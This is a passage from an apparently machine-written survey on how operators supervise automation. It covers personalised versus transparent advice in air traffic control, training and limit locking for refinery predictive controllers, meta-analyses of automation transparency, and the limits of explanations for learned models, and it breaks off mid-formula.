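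The trainees understood the fuller display better, and with it they more often solved conflicts by changing speed. However, the researchers had taken each trainee's "own" solutions from sessions with the simpler display, so the trainee might no longer have chosen them. A new display can change people's strategies, and an algorithm that matched their old strategies will then no longer match what they do.

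### MAHALO's test of both remedies

The European project MAHALO set out to compare conformance with transparency. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* names the four combinations. Advice that differs from what the person would do is "stupid AI" without an explanation and "peculiar AI" with one. Advice that matches what the person would do is "confusing AI" without an explanation and "perfect AI" with one. The researchers expected transparency to help most when the advice differed from what the person would have chosen.

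Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe the experiment. Thirty-four air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The recommendations were of three kinds:

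- personal, which followed the participant's own earlier solutions;
- group, from a neural network trained on solutions from many participants;
- optimised, from an algorithm that ignored people's preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their paths.

The display also had three levels. The lowest showed only a line for the recommended heading. The middle level added a solution space diagram, and the highest added a written explanation that included the target separation. Every participant saw all nine combinations of advice and display in each of two traffic scenarios, A and B.

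| Site and scenario | Which advice participants agreed with more | Mean change to the separation: personal, group, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised, over both others | 1.62, 1.52, 0.54 nautical miles |
| Italy, B | Depended on the display | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised, over group | 0.70, 1.45, 2.02 nautical miles |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, over optimised | Largest for optimised |

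The right-hand column shows how far participants' final solutions differed from the separation the advice was meant to achieve. In Sweden, the personal advice did about as well as the researchers had hoped. But in Italian scenario A, participants preferred the optimised advice to advice derived from their own behaviour.

Part of the reason is that the optimised advice differed between the two sites. In Italy it came early, with a small turn and a separation of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5. The personal advice was also unreliable, because the researchers had too little data to train a neural network for each person. They instead based it on patterns in that person's six attempts at each conflict, and most people had varied their solutions.

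More transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, though the ratings tended to get worse. Westin and colleagues think this is because the fuller displays showed the intended separation, so participants could compare it with the margin they preferred. They divided participants by how close their usual margin was to that of the optimised advice. In Italian scenario B, with the written explanation, the median change to the separation was zero for the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles for the other half. The explanation seems to have revealed a real disagreement. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people make an informed decision, which won't always be to accept the advice.

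The experiment did not test whether either remedy helps people supervise an algorithm that is hard to follow. Each recommendation was to turn one aircraft to avoid another. In Sweden, even with only the line on the screen, the middle half of the participants rated their understanding of the personal advice between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, which left little room for explanations to improve it. The experiment also measured how people responded to advice, not how well they caught bad advice. The results support the view that people respond better to advice close to their preferences, but only weakly support the authors' suggestion that personalised systems may need less transparency.

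CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary of the project, reports that participants were open to using the system but reluctant to accept its solutions without inspecting them. They would therefore still need a display that let them inspect the solutions, however closely these matched their habits.

### Wrong, conflicting and modest expectations

Lee and Seppelt object to expectation matching partly because mental models often contain misconceptions. An operator who expects the paper machine to hold moisture at the size press exactly on target has misunderstood how the two dryer sections interact. An algorithm that met this expectation would leave the paper wetter at the reel.

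Operators also differ. In Swedish scenario A, the group advice was the least popular of the three kinds, and participants seemed to find it harder to understand. Personal advice avoids this problem for someone working alone at a screen, but every shift at a refinery uses the same controller. If it behaved differently for each shift, incoming operators would have more to work out. Westin likewise suggests that flight decks may be better suited to automation that keeps everyone's methods alike.

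Some differences are small enough to handle with a setting. The two drivers that Goodrich and Boer compared settled at significantly different headways behind another car, but each was consistent from one trial to the next. An ACC with an adjustable gap could suit both. For air traffic control, Westin and colleagues similarly propose an aid that optimises the solution but lets people set their preferred separation. Adding such a setting is probably the most promising form of expectation matching, because it lets the operator choose one important quantity and keeps the algorithm's advantage elsewhere.

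A refinery MPC that behaved exactly as operators expected would keep their usual safety margin and lose much of its financial advantage. The plant would do better to teach operators why the controller runs the plant so close to its limits and to show them which limits it has reached.

Westin warns that users may accept and trust a system that solves problems in their own style, regardless of how well it performs. A display that lets users check the advice independently is more important with such a system.

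### Teaching operators how the controller works

Training changes the operator's mental model rather than the algorithm. Boder describes two forms of training for MPC. In training at the panel, an engineer sits with each operator during a shift and explains how the controller works and how to switch it on and off, change its limits and drop variables that aren't critical. Classroom training typically takes a day and combines presentations with exercises on a process simulator, preferably one that includes the operators' own units. Boder thinks classroom training should supplement training at the panel, not replace it.

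He has also seen operators start a shift without ever having encountered the controller, because they had been on a long break or normally worked outside. He thinks it is reasonable for such an operator to turn the controller off, and recommends that engineers keep a list of everyone who needs training.

Forbes and colleagues suggest discussing simple cases where the controller does something unexpected but correct, such as the apparent overshoot on the paper machine. They would also show operators the predicted values and the limits that keep a variable off target. The training and the display support each other, since a mark showing that a dryer section has reached its maximum steam pressure is more useful to an operator who has learned what follows from it.

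A simulator could teach the effects of clamping in a few minutes. In the invented plant with the faulty column sensor, a trainee could lower the column's limit from 10 to 0, watch the controller cut the feed instead of raising it, and then restore the limit. Learning this on the real plant might take years and mean losing a lot of production. Simulator practice is also closer to how Bainbridge thought people learn a process, by acting on it and seeing what happens.

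The evidence that such instruction improves supervision is weak. Boder writes from experience, as do Forbes and colleagues, and neither source compares trained and untrained operators on the same controller. Trained operators at Saudi Aramco use MPC more, but better maintenance may be part of the reason. In the Federal Highway Administration's driving experiment, everyone received the briefing about the cruise control's limits, so the briefing's effect is unknown.

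The 737 studies suggest that ordinary training has limits, since even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge and some couldn't apply what they knew. This is a reason for training to include practice with rare events as well as explanations of the system, though the studies didn't compare different kinds of training.

Training can also cover the wrong skills. Lee and Seppelt report that 75 percent of the items on a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators tested skills that newer radar had automated. The exam gave too little weight to interpreting the automation and applying the rules of navigation, which the new equipment had made more important. They add that organisations often reduce training after automating a job because the remaining work looks easy.

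How far training can replace a display depends partly on who the operators are. A refinery can train everyone who works at its panels, but a carmaker sells to people with very different backgrounds. Goodrich and Boer doubt that training would work for all of them, or that drivers could suppress old habits in an emergency. The value of training also depends on whether the information changes. A driver can learn once that the ACC can't make an emergency stop, but a refinery operator can't learn in advance which limits will be active on a given afternoon.

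### Locking the limits

A plant can also stop operators from making the changes that cause trouble. According to Boder, most plants let operators change the limits on manipulated and controlled variables and drop any that aren't critical, but a few lock some of the limits, so that operators can only turn the controller on or off and change the limits essential for operation.

When the limits are locked, operators can't gradually narrow them until the controller has nothing left to adjust. If they don't like what it does, they have to turn it off, which forces the engineers to deal with the problem. Boder says the drawback is that good operators may become less creative and think less about the plant's constraints. He says either approach may be better for a particular site.

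In the invented plant, suppose the controller adds 13 a day to profit with normal limits, 5 with the column clamped and 0 when it is off. If the column's sensor fails and the operator is free to clamp the column, the plant loses 8 a day until someone removes the clamp. If the limits are locked, an operator who doesn't trust the sensor has to turn the controller off, and the plant loses 13 a day until technicians repair the sensor.

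| Repair time | Clamp left on after the repair | Loss with free limits | Loss with locked limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 days | 8 | 13 |
| 1 day | 30 days | 248 | 13 |
| 30 days | 0 days | 240 | 390 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 480 | 390 |

Locking the limits works better when technicians repair faults quickly and operators forget to remove clamps for a long time. A plant with slow repairs and careful operators should leave the limits unlocked. Boder's point about forcing engineers to act makes the case for locking slightly stronger than the table shows, since repairs might take less time with the controller off.

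If the limits are locked so that nobody can clamp a variable, a display like the Elucidator no longer needs to show clamps, but the rest of the display becomes more important. An operator who sees the feed fall and can't adjust any limits can only leave the controller alone or turn it off. To choose between these, the operator needs to know why the feed fell.

A compromise would be to let operators clamp a variable for a fixed period, after which the normal limit returns unless someone renews the clamp. This would deal with forgotten clamps and still let operators respond to a bad sensor at night. The screen would have to warn the operator before the clamp expired, or the controller might return to the full range while the sensor was still wrong.

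## Does automation transparency improve performance?

An operator who can't change a locked limit still needs to know why the feed fell. Much of the recent research on giving operators this kind of information uses the term "automation transparency". *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes it as a long-held principle that the operator's screens should directly show the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects.

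Many kinds of feedback can make automation transparent, including a vibration that signals a mode change, a gauge that shows a clamp, and a sentence that gives the reason for a move. A display can also be very useful without making the automation transparent. A plot of temperature and pressure against the boiling curve would help someone running the plant by hand, because it shows the process rather than the controller. The full gain matrix at Burnaby shows a great deal about the controller, but in a form that few operators could use during an upset.

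With such a broad aim, two experiments on "transparency" may have tested very different things. This makes their results hard to combine.

### Goals, reasoning and projected outcomes

Many experimenters describe their displays with a three-level scheme that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. A Level 1 display shows the automation's goals and intentions, Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds the outcomes it projects. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the scheme partly to Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean and anticipates what will happen next.

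A task from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) can illustrate all three. Participants choose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, and an aid called the Recommender suggests one. The better vehicle has the better combination of travel time, fuel consumption and how hard it is to discover. The weight of each factor varies from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain along the route can change the factors' values. The numbers in these example screens are invented.

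| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals | The Recommender suggests the boat. In its table, the row for travel time is taller than the others because travel time counts for 80 percent in this mission. |
| 2. Reasoning | The screen adds a bar for the boat's travel time of 20 minutes. Above the bar are a rain symbol and "+6", so the participant can see that the Recommender has allowed for rain. |
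| 3. Projected outcomes | The boat's bar now ends at 26 minutes and the aircraft's at 31, with a green border around the better one. |

For a refinery controller, Level 1 might show that it is maximising the feed, Level 2 that a column downstream has reached its pressure limit, and Level 3 that the feed will be 3 percent lower in an hour. The Elucidator's symbols and bars provide Level 1 and much of Level 2.

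The levels describe what information a display contains, so a Level 3 display can still present it badly. Experimenters also tend to add several levels at once. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, compared roughly Level 1 with all three levels together, so their results can't show whether the reasoning or the projection made the difference.

### Four attempts to pool the evidence

Bhaskara reviewed the five experiments available in 2017. Information about the automation's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two of them, adding more information made performance worse. Transparency didn't seem to affect response time or workload. The results for trust conflicted. In one experiment, trust rose only when the display included information about uncertainty. In another, information about the automation's reasoning raised trust, but information about uncertainty did not.

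Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in 2022. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports that they found transparency improved performance overall, but more transparency was not always better. Several experiments found no gain in accuracy, and none found a statistically significant loss. These results are hard to reconcile with the two experiments in which Bhaskara reports worse performance, unless the reviews covered different experiments or used different measures.

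Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, calculated average effects, which Short reports. Across all conditions, transparency raised trust by 0.81 and dependence on the automation by 0.45, and lowered error rates by 0.99. They also separated routine work from cases in which the automation failed:

| Effect of transparency on | Routine work | When the automation fails |
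|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these figures are in standard deviations, as such effect sizes usually are, the average person with transparent automation would make fewer errors than about 85 percent of people without it in routine work, and fewer than about 67 percent when the automation failed. The rise in dependence is puzzling, because depending more on automation that has failed should normally produce more errors. One possible explanation is that the two results came from different sets of experiments.

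The least favourable analysis comes from Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. One of her analyses combined ten studies in which the experimenters had added a single type of information about the automation. For each study she calculated *d*, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. She then took a weighted average:

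mean effect = Σ(*w* × *d*) / Σ*w*, where *w* = 1/(*v* + *τ*²)

Here *v* is the uncertainty of a study's result, expressed as a variance, so large and precise studies count for more. *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies between studies. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from this analysis that transparency improves task performance on average, but ten studies may be too few to detect a moderate benefit.

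She also asked what would happen if someone made a new system transparent, which is the question a designer faces. The answer depends heavily on *τ*. As an invented example, suppose the mean effect were 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and *τ* were 0.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, but the range for the effect in one new system would run from about −0.9 to 1.5. Even if transparency helped on average, it could easily do harm in the designer's system.

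### Why the analyses disagree

The analyses probably disagree partly because they counted different things as transparency. Short, following Sargent and colleagues, included explanations of how a system works, ratings of its confidence and the raw data behind its advice. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised trials that disclosed information about the automation, and she separated trials that added one type of information from those that added several. Going from no information to a full account of the automation may well have a larger effect than adding a single item.

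Individual experiments suggest that these differences in content matter. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. People followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when instructions given beforehand explained which features of the situation it used. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation had no benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues also found no overall improvement from confidence ratings. Pooling explanations with confidence ratings would therefore produce an average effect that is inaccurate for both.

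*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when the display also recommended a decision. Perhaps the information helped people evaluate a proposal more than it helped them solve the problem themselves. If so, results from aids that give advice may not apply to a refinery controller, which usually acts without proposing anything first.

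Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, which used a machine-learning aid for maintaining hydraulic equipment, found no evidence that showing a rationale helped its 24 participants. They were chemical engineering students, and experiments in this field often use students. Professionals might benefit less, because they may already know what the display shows, or more, because they may be the only people who know enough to use it. Her analysis of ten studies couldn't settle this because eight of them fell into the same one of her three skill categories.

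Researchers from both sides of the dispute over the lumberjack effect were also involved in this research. Wickens co-wrote the favourable meta-analysis and co-advised Short's thesis, while Jamieson was one of Rajabiyazdi's mentors. Rajabiyazdi acknowledges that she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find no effect stay unpublished. Such bias would probably make the published studies overstate the benefit.

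### When the advice is right, and when it is wrong

An average across all decisions can hide the cases that matter most to a supervisor. Tatasciore and colleagues separated those cases from the rest. In their study, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions, and participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its plan or choose the other one.

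With high transparency, participants accepted *correct* advice more often. The increase was 0.57 standard deviations when the screen also showed the Recommender's confidence and 0.70 when it didn't. Participants also made their correct decisions faster, found the work slightly less demanding and trusted the Recommender more. But they were no better at rejecting *wrong* advice.

This is striking because the high-transparency screen displayed the Recommender's mistakes. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain, the map showed a rain symbol on the vehicle's route, but there was no rain symbol above the bar. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the wrong number appeared above the bar. Participants also had to work out whether a mistake changed the answer, because on some missions the Recommender made a mistake but still gave the right advice. The screen showed them the Recommender's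 answer in a green border.

The usual summary statistics make such a result sound better. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Researchers calculate sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, as

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose *H* rises from 80 to 88 percent while *F* stays at 40. Sensitivity then rises from 1.10 to 1.43, although people catch no more of the aid's mistakes than before. The corresponding measure of bias also shifts towards agreement.

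The practical value of greater transparency depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an invented example of 100 missions, the automation gives 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. With greater transparency, people reject 9 correct recommendations instead of 15, but they still accept 10 wrong ones. If rejecting correct advice counts as 1 unit of harm and accepting wrong advice counts as 10, total harm falls from 115 to 109 units, or by about 5 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 75 to 81 percent, so a designer who looked only at accuracy might expect a much larger benefit.

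Other experiments with the same kind of task had somewhat different results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one from 2021 in which higher transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, it made them better, but only when the aid was often wrong. When the aid was usually right, participants may not have looked closely enough at the display to catch the aid's mistakes. This resembles the complacency that Wickens described in people whose automation had always worked.

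Two attempts to make people examine automated advice more closely had little success. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, half the participants saw on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected more wrong advice when it was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more correct advice, so the confidence ratings produced no overall gain. High transparency didn't help them distinguish the two. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received instructions to take their time and check the display carefully. These instructions didn't make their decisions more accurate, though higher transparency did.

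*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports an exception to the finding that transparency improves accuracy. More transparency made decisions faster and led people to check the automation less, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. The same people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were high. Less checking saves time if the display makes the checks unnecessary, but it could be dangerous if the display only makes the advice look convincing.

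The type of failure also matters. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school because of forecast snow, and showed some the raw data behind the forecast. In the first experiment, forecasts were wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with the forecast even when it was wrong. In the second, the algorithm had miscalculated, and the raw data could reveal the error. Short found only a trend toward transparency helping more when the forecasts were less reliable. Her distinction also applies to the paper machine, where a display of the controller's reasoning would not reveal an outdated gain.

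### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in three experiments with licensed nuclear plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. In the first two experiments, transparent displays made the automation of individual plant components visible, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold). Crews performed better with these displays.

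The benefit did not appear in the third experiment, which made procedure automation transparent. This automation took control of the plant to carry out procedures, and separate screens showed what it was doing. In her slides, Rajabiyazdi says that participants in the research performed worst when the automation was more capable and disclosed information about itself, although their trust was well calibrated. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

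This is probably the most relevant result for Lee and Seppelt's tradeoff, because they describe it in a discussion of automated agents. If transparency works for an interlock but not for automation that runs the plant, it helps least where operators have the most to understand. But the experiments differed in more than the type of automation. The agent had its own displays, which may have drawn the crew's attention away from the plant, and the crew's job changed from operating to supervising. An experiment that showed the agent's intentions on the ordinary plant screens would help separate these explanations.

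Tatasciore and colleagues are more optimistic about experiments with professionals. They cite four that used experts and realistic tasks, including this one, and say that these generally support a benefit. In another of the four, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. However, Tatasciore and colleagues also see the navigator study as a warning about using transparency where decisions are urgent.

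### When the operator is busy

Reading an explanation takes time that operators could spend watching the plant or the road. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept advice about uninhabited vehicles. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate and reported a higher workload. Transparency improved accuracy, but it didn't offset the harm from time pressure.

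Transparency can help hurried operators even if it doesn't reduce the accuracy they lose by hurrying. In an invented example, operators using a plain display are 75 percent accurate with 25 seconds to respond and 68 percent accurate with 12. If transparency adds 6 points in both cases, hurrying still lowers accuracy by 7 points, but the hurried operators are now 74 percent accurate. However, 12 seconds is a long time for a driver whose cruise control has just reached its braking limit.

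*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that higher transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better attentional control, the ability to direct and hold one's attention. Operators may temporarily lose some of this ability in an emergency, as the first officer of Lion Air 610 seems to have done. If the same pattern holds as one person's attentional control varies, a transparent display that works well on a quiet shift might help little in an emergency.

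More information can also increase workload. Bond compared low, medium and high transparency in a simulated fishing task. Performance and situation awareness didn't change, but participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased. Bhaskara also suggests that too much information may overwhelm an operator. However, van de Merwe's review found no added workload when people responded to an aid's proposals or supervised its actions.

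### Twenty-four army aviators

The US Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, they simultaneously kept a moving circle on a target, watched warning lights, retuned radios and managed fuel. A program estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. The automation could take over a task when the estimate rose above an upper threshold and give it back when the estimate fell below a lower one.

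Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. In the transparent conditions, an extra panel displayed the estimated workload and the two thresholds. In the opaque conditions, the aviators saw only a switch for each task. The automation either suggested a change and waited for the aviator to accept it, or made the change itself.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and worsened multitasking and monitoring. They recommend opaque displays by default, with more information available selectively or on demand. But the averages in their report seem to show the opposite effects. Before the analysis, they reversed the sign of each performance score so that a higher number would mean more workload. The table restores the original signs.

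| Measure | Opaque, automation acts | Opaque, aviator decides | Transparent, automation acts | Transparent, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for monitoring lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension of the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload, 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

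Higher is better in every row except the last. On these figures, the aviators multitasked more efficiently and monitored the lights better with the transparent panel. Their workload ratings hardly differed. Vogl and colleagues also write that opaque displays improved projection, the ability to anticipate what comes next, but the average projection scores are much higher with transparent displays. Only comprehension was better with opaque displays, mainly when the automation acted by itself.

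Either the table or the interpretation may have a sign error. Until this is resolved, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload, and it could be evidence of a benefit. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust somewhat how the automation made its decisions, so they had more control as well as more information.

The result for authority is clearer because the averages support the conclusion. Comprehension was higher when the aviators decided whether to accept a change, at 0.85 against 0.70 with the opaque display and 0.82 against 0.57 with the transparent one. Lee and Seppelt call this the difference between management by consent and management by exception. One question was which tasks had been automated during the last round, which an aviator who had approved each change would remember more easily. In this study, asking for the operator's approval seems to have improved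 comprehension more than explaining the automation's actions did.

### Adjusting the display to the operator

If extra information helps a calm operator but burdens a busy one, a system might vary how much it shows. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that does this based on the person's estimated trust and workload.

In their simulation, participants search 15 buildings as fast as possible on each mission, and gunmen may be inside. A search takes about 7 seconds in heavy armour, which prevents injury, and 3 seconds in light armour. Meeting gunmen in light armour costs another 20 seconds. A robot surveys each building first and recommends which armour to wear. If *p* is the chance that gunmen are present, light armour is faster on average when

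3 + 20*p* < 7

or when *p* is below 20 percent. The low-transparency screen reports only whether the robot has found gunmen and which armour it recommends. A participant can't tell from this whether the remaining danger is 1 percent or 30. The medium level adds a bar that indicates how much danger the robot perceives, and there is also a high level.

The system can't observe trust or workload directly, so it infers them from behaviour. Agreeing with the robot suggests trust, and slow responses suggest a high workload. Suppose that people with high trust agree with 95 percent of recommendations and people with low trust agree with 60 percent, and that the system initially considers both equally likely. If the participant then disagrees once, the estimated chance of high trust becomes

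(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.11

A full model also includes how trust and workload change after good and bad advice. The system uses this model to choose the level of transparency that should lead to the best performance later. Akash and colleagues tested three such policies against an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that varying transparency can optimise the joint performance of person and machine.

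The assumption that agreement depends only on trust is the weak point. The system cannot distinguish a participant who spots and rejects a bad recommendation from one who distrusts the robot. If it responded by trying to raise the participant's trust, it would undermine good supervision. A refinery operator who switched off a controller with an outdated model would present the same problem, because the system could not detect that the operator was right.

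An adaptive display also adds an algorithm that the operator may not understand. If a panel disappears during an upset because the system estimates that workload is high, the operator may wonder whether the controller has changed mode. Letting the operator open the explanation on demand, as Vogl and colleagues suggest, avoids this confusion but gives a busy operator one more decision to make.

### The comparison that is missing

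Nearly all of these experiments hold the algorithm constant and change what people can see of it. They help show whether a designer who has already chosen an algorithm should explain it. Lee and Seppelt's tradeoff concerns the earlier choice between a complex algorithm and a simpler one that people understand without much help.

The invented scores for joint performance in this table show why the usual experiment can't settle that choice.

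| | Complex, unexplained | Complex, explained | Simple, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Plant B | 60 | 66 | 63 |

An experimenter who only compared the complex algorithm with and without the explanation would find a 6-point gain at both plants and might recommend the explanation at both. But the simple algorithm would still be the better choice at Plant A, while at Plant B the complex algorithm is worth using only with the explanation.

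The algorithms in these experiments also tend to be simple. The Recommender adjusts three numbers for each vehicle and weighs them, and participants practised doing this by hand on 20 missions before seeing any advice. The Army's automation compares an estimate with two thresholds. People can misunderstand such systems, but both are far simpler than a controller with 108 variables whose best move depends on which limits are active.

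Short describes a few experiments that come closer. They varied an aid's reliability along with its transparency, so in principle they allow a comparison between a more reliable aid without an explanation and a less reliable one with an explanation. In one, with aids that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, greater reliability and greater transparency each improved performance, and neither changed the effect of the other. But the more reliable aid wasn't harder to understand, so the experiment didn't test the added complexity that is supposed to come with greater capability.

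The Federal Highway Administration's cruise control experiment also varied both the algorithm and the display, but its more capable algorithm was also more predictable, so drivers did not have to trade understanding for capability. The air traffic experiment that compared personalised advice with transparency varied the algorithm and the display too, but its advice was easy to follow.

Researchers could make the missing comparison on the simulated plant at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. One group of operators would supervise simple loops, a second would supervise a predictive controller with a table of numbers, and a third would supervise the same controller with a display of its limits and reasons. A fourth group, with simple loops and a better display, would show whether the display helps as much with simple loops as with the predictive controller. The trials would need to last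 long enough for operators to learn the plant, and to include upsets and periods when the controller's model is wrong. Researchers could measure production, mishandled events and how well operators predict the controller's next move. The prediction results would show whether any gain from the display came from understanding the algorithm.

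## When the algorithm is learned from data

A refinery's predictive controller is hard to follow, but engineers decided what it should optimise, and a display can show the gains and limits it uses. With machine learning, engineers choose a flexible type of program, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. The trained program may control a plant or advise a doctor very well even though not even the engineers can say what most of those numbers mean.

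The difference is partly one of degree, because engineers also estimate a predictive controller's gains from data. But each gain measures something an operator might ask about, such as how much the moisture at the reel falls when the steam in section 4 goes up by one unit. An engineer can judge whether the value is plausible and correct it if it isn't.

### What is left for a display to draw

Suppose a refinery replaced its predictive controller with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. A hypothetical network with 108 inputs, two layers of 100 units and 40 outputs would have 24,800 weights, about nine times the number of gains in the Burnaby matrix.

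The bigger problem is that a single weight has no meaning by itself. It affects the outputs through many paths, and its effect depends on the inputs at that moment. Engineers could estimate something like a gain by raising one input slightly and recording how the outputs change, but the number might hold only near the plant's present state. The network also contains nothing like the limits that operators widen or clamp. Engineers can add limits outside it, such as a maximum valve opening, and a display could show when the network's output reached one, but not why.

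An explanation of a network is therefore usually a second, simpler model that copies most of the network's behaviour. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the network in 90 percent of cases, an operator can't tell whether the present case is one of the other 10 percent. The Elucidator's gauges don't have this problem, because they show the same limits that the controller uses. A bad sensor can make the gauges misleading about the plant, but they still represent the controller accurately.

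An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs well can still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may combine them in a nonlinear way that ProPublica's model missed.

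Two temperatures in a refinery that always rise together could cause the same confusion. An explanation might attribute the network's move to one of them when the network was using the other. The operator would probably discover the mistake only when the two readings diverged, perhaps because a sensor had failed.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, someone who has only the explanation should be able to predict the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use this as a test of explanations in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input and measure how closely the total matches the model's outputs on new data. They adjust only the overall level, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

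One kind of explanation they test is partial dependence, the model's average output when one input is fixed at a given value and the others keep their values from the data. In an invented example, a network sets a valve's opening based on temperature and pressure, and all four combinations of low and high are equally common.

| Temperature | Pressure | Valve opening | Opening rebuilt from the explanation |
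|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 20% | 10% |
| High | Low | 30% | 40% |
| Low | High | 30% | 40% |
| High | High | 80% | 70% |

The valve opening averages 40 percent overall, but 55 when the temperature is high and 25 when it is low. According to the explanation, a high temperature therefore adds 15 points and a low one subtracts 15. Pressure has the same effect, and adding the two gives the last column. The explanation accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the opening, but it is off by 10 points in every case. It can't express the rule that the network opens the valve wide only when both readings are high.

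Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, as they are here, partial dependence gives the best possible explanation of this additive kind. The guarantee doesn't hold when inputs depend on each other, as temperatures and pressures in a plant usually do. Selbæk and Hammer also compared several methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. With independent inputs, partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a single output among the inputs. SHAP did better on real data with dependent inputs, so a designer can't assume a method that worked on one plant's data will work on another's.

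They also damaged some explanations by known amounts and tested whether six measures of explanation quality could detect the damage. The measures that give higher scores to simple or sparse explanations scored the damaged versions above the originals. Display designers have good reasons to want simple explanations, but they should be wary, because errors can make an explanation simpler.

The test measures how much information an explanation contains, but people may still fail to use that information, as they did in some experiments on automation transparency. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed results in research on human oversight too. In some studies, operators caught automated systems' errors, but training and confidence scores have improved oversight only inconsistently.

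### The most accurate adviser may not be the most useful

Someone who can't follow how an algorithm learned from data reaches its answers may still be able to learn when to rely on it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a simple model. For each case, a person sees the system's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case unaided.

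- A correct decision is worth 1, and a wrong one costs *β*.
- Solving a case costs *λ* in time and effort, while accepting costs nothing.
- A person who solves a case gets it right with probability *a*.

If the system is right with probability *p*, the average values of the two choices are

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*) × *β*

solve: *a* − (1 − *a*) × *β* − *λ*

so the person should accept when

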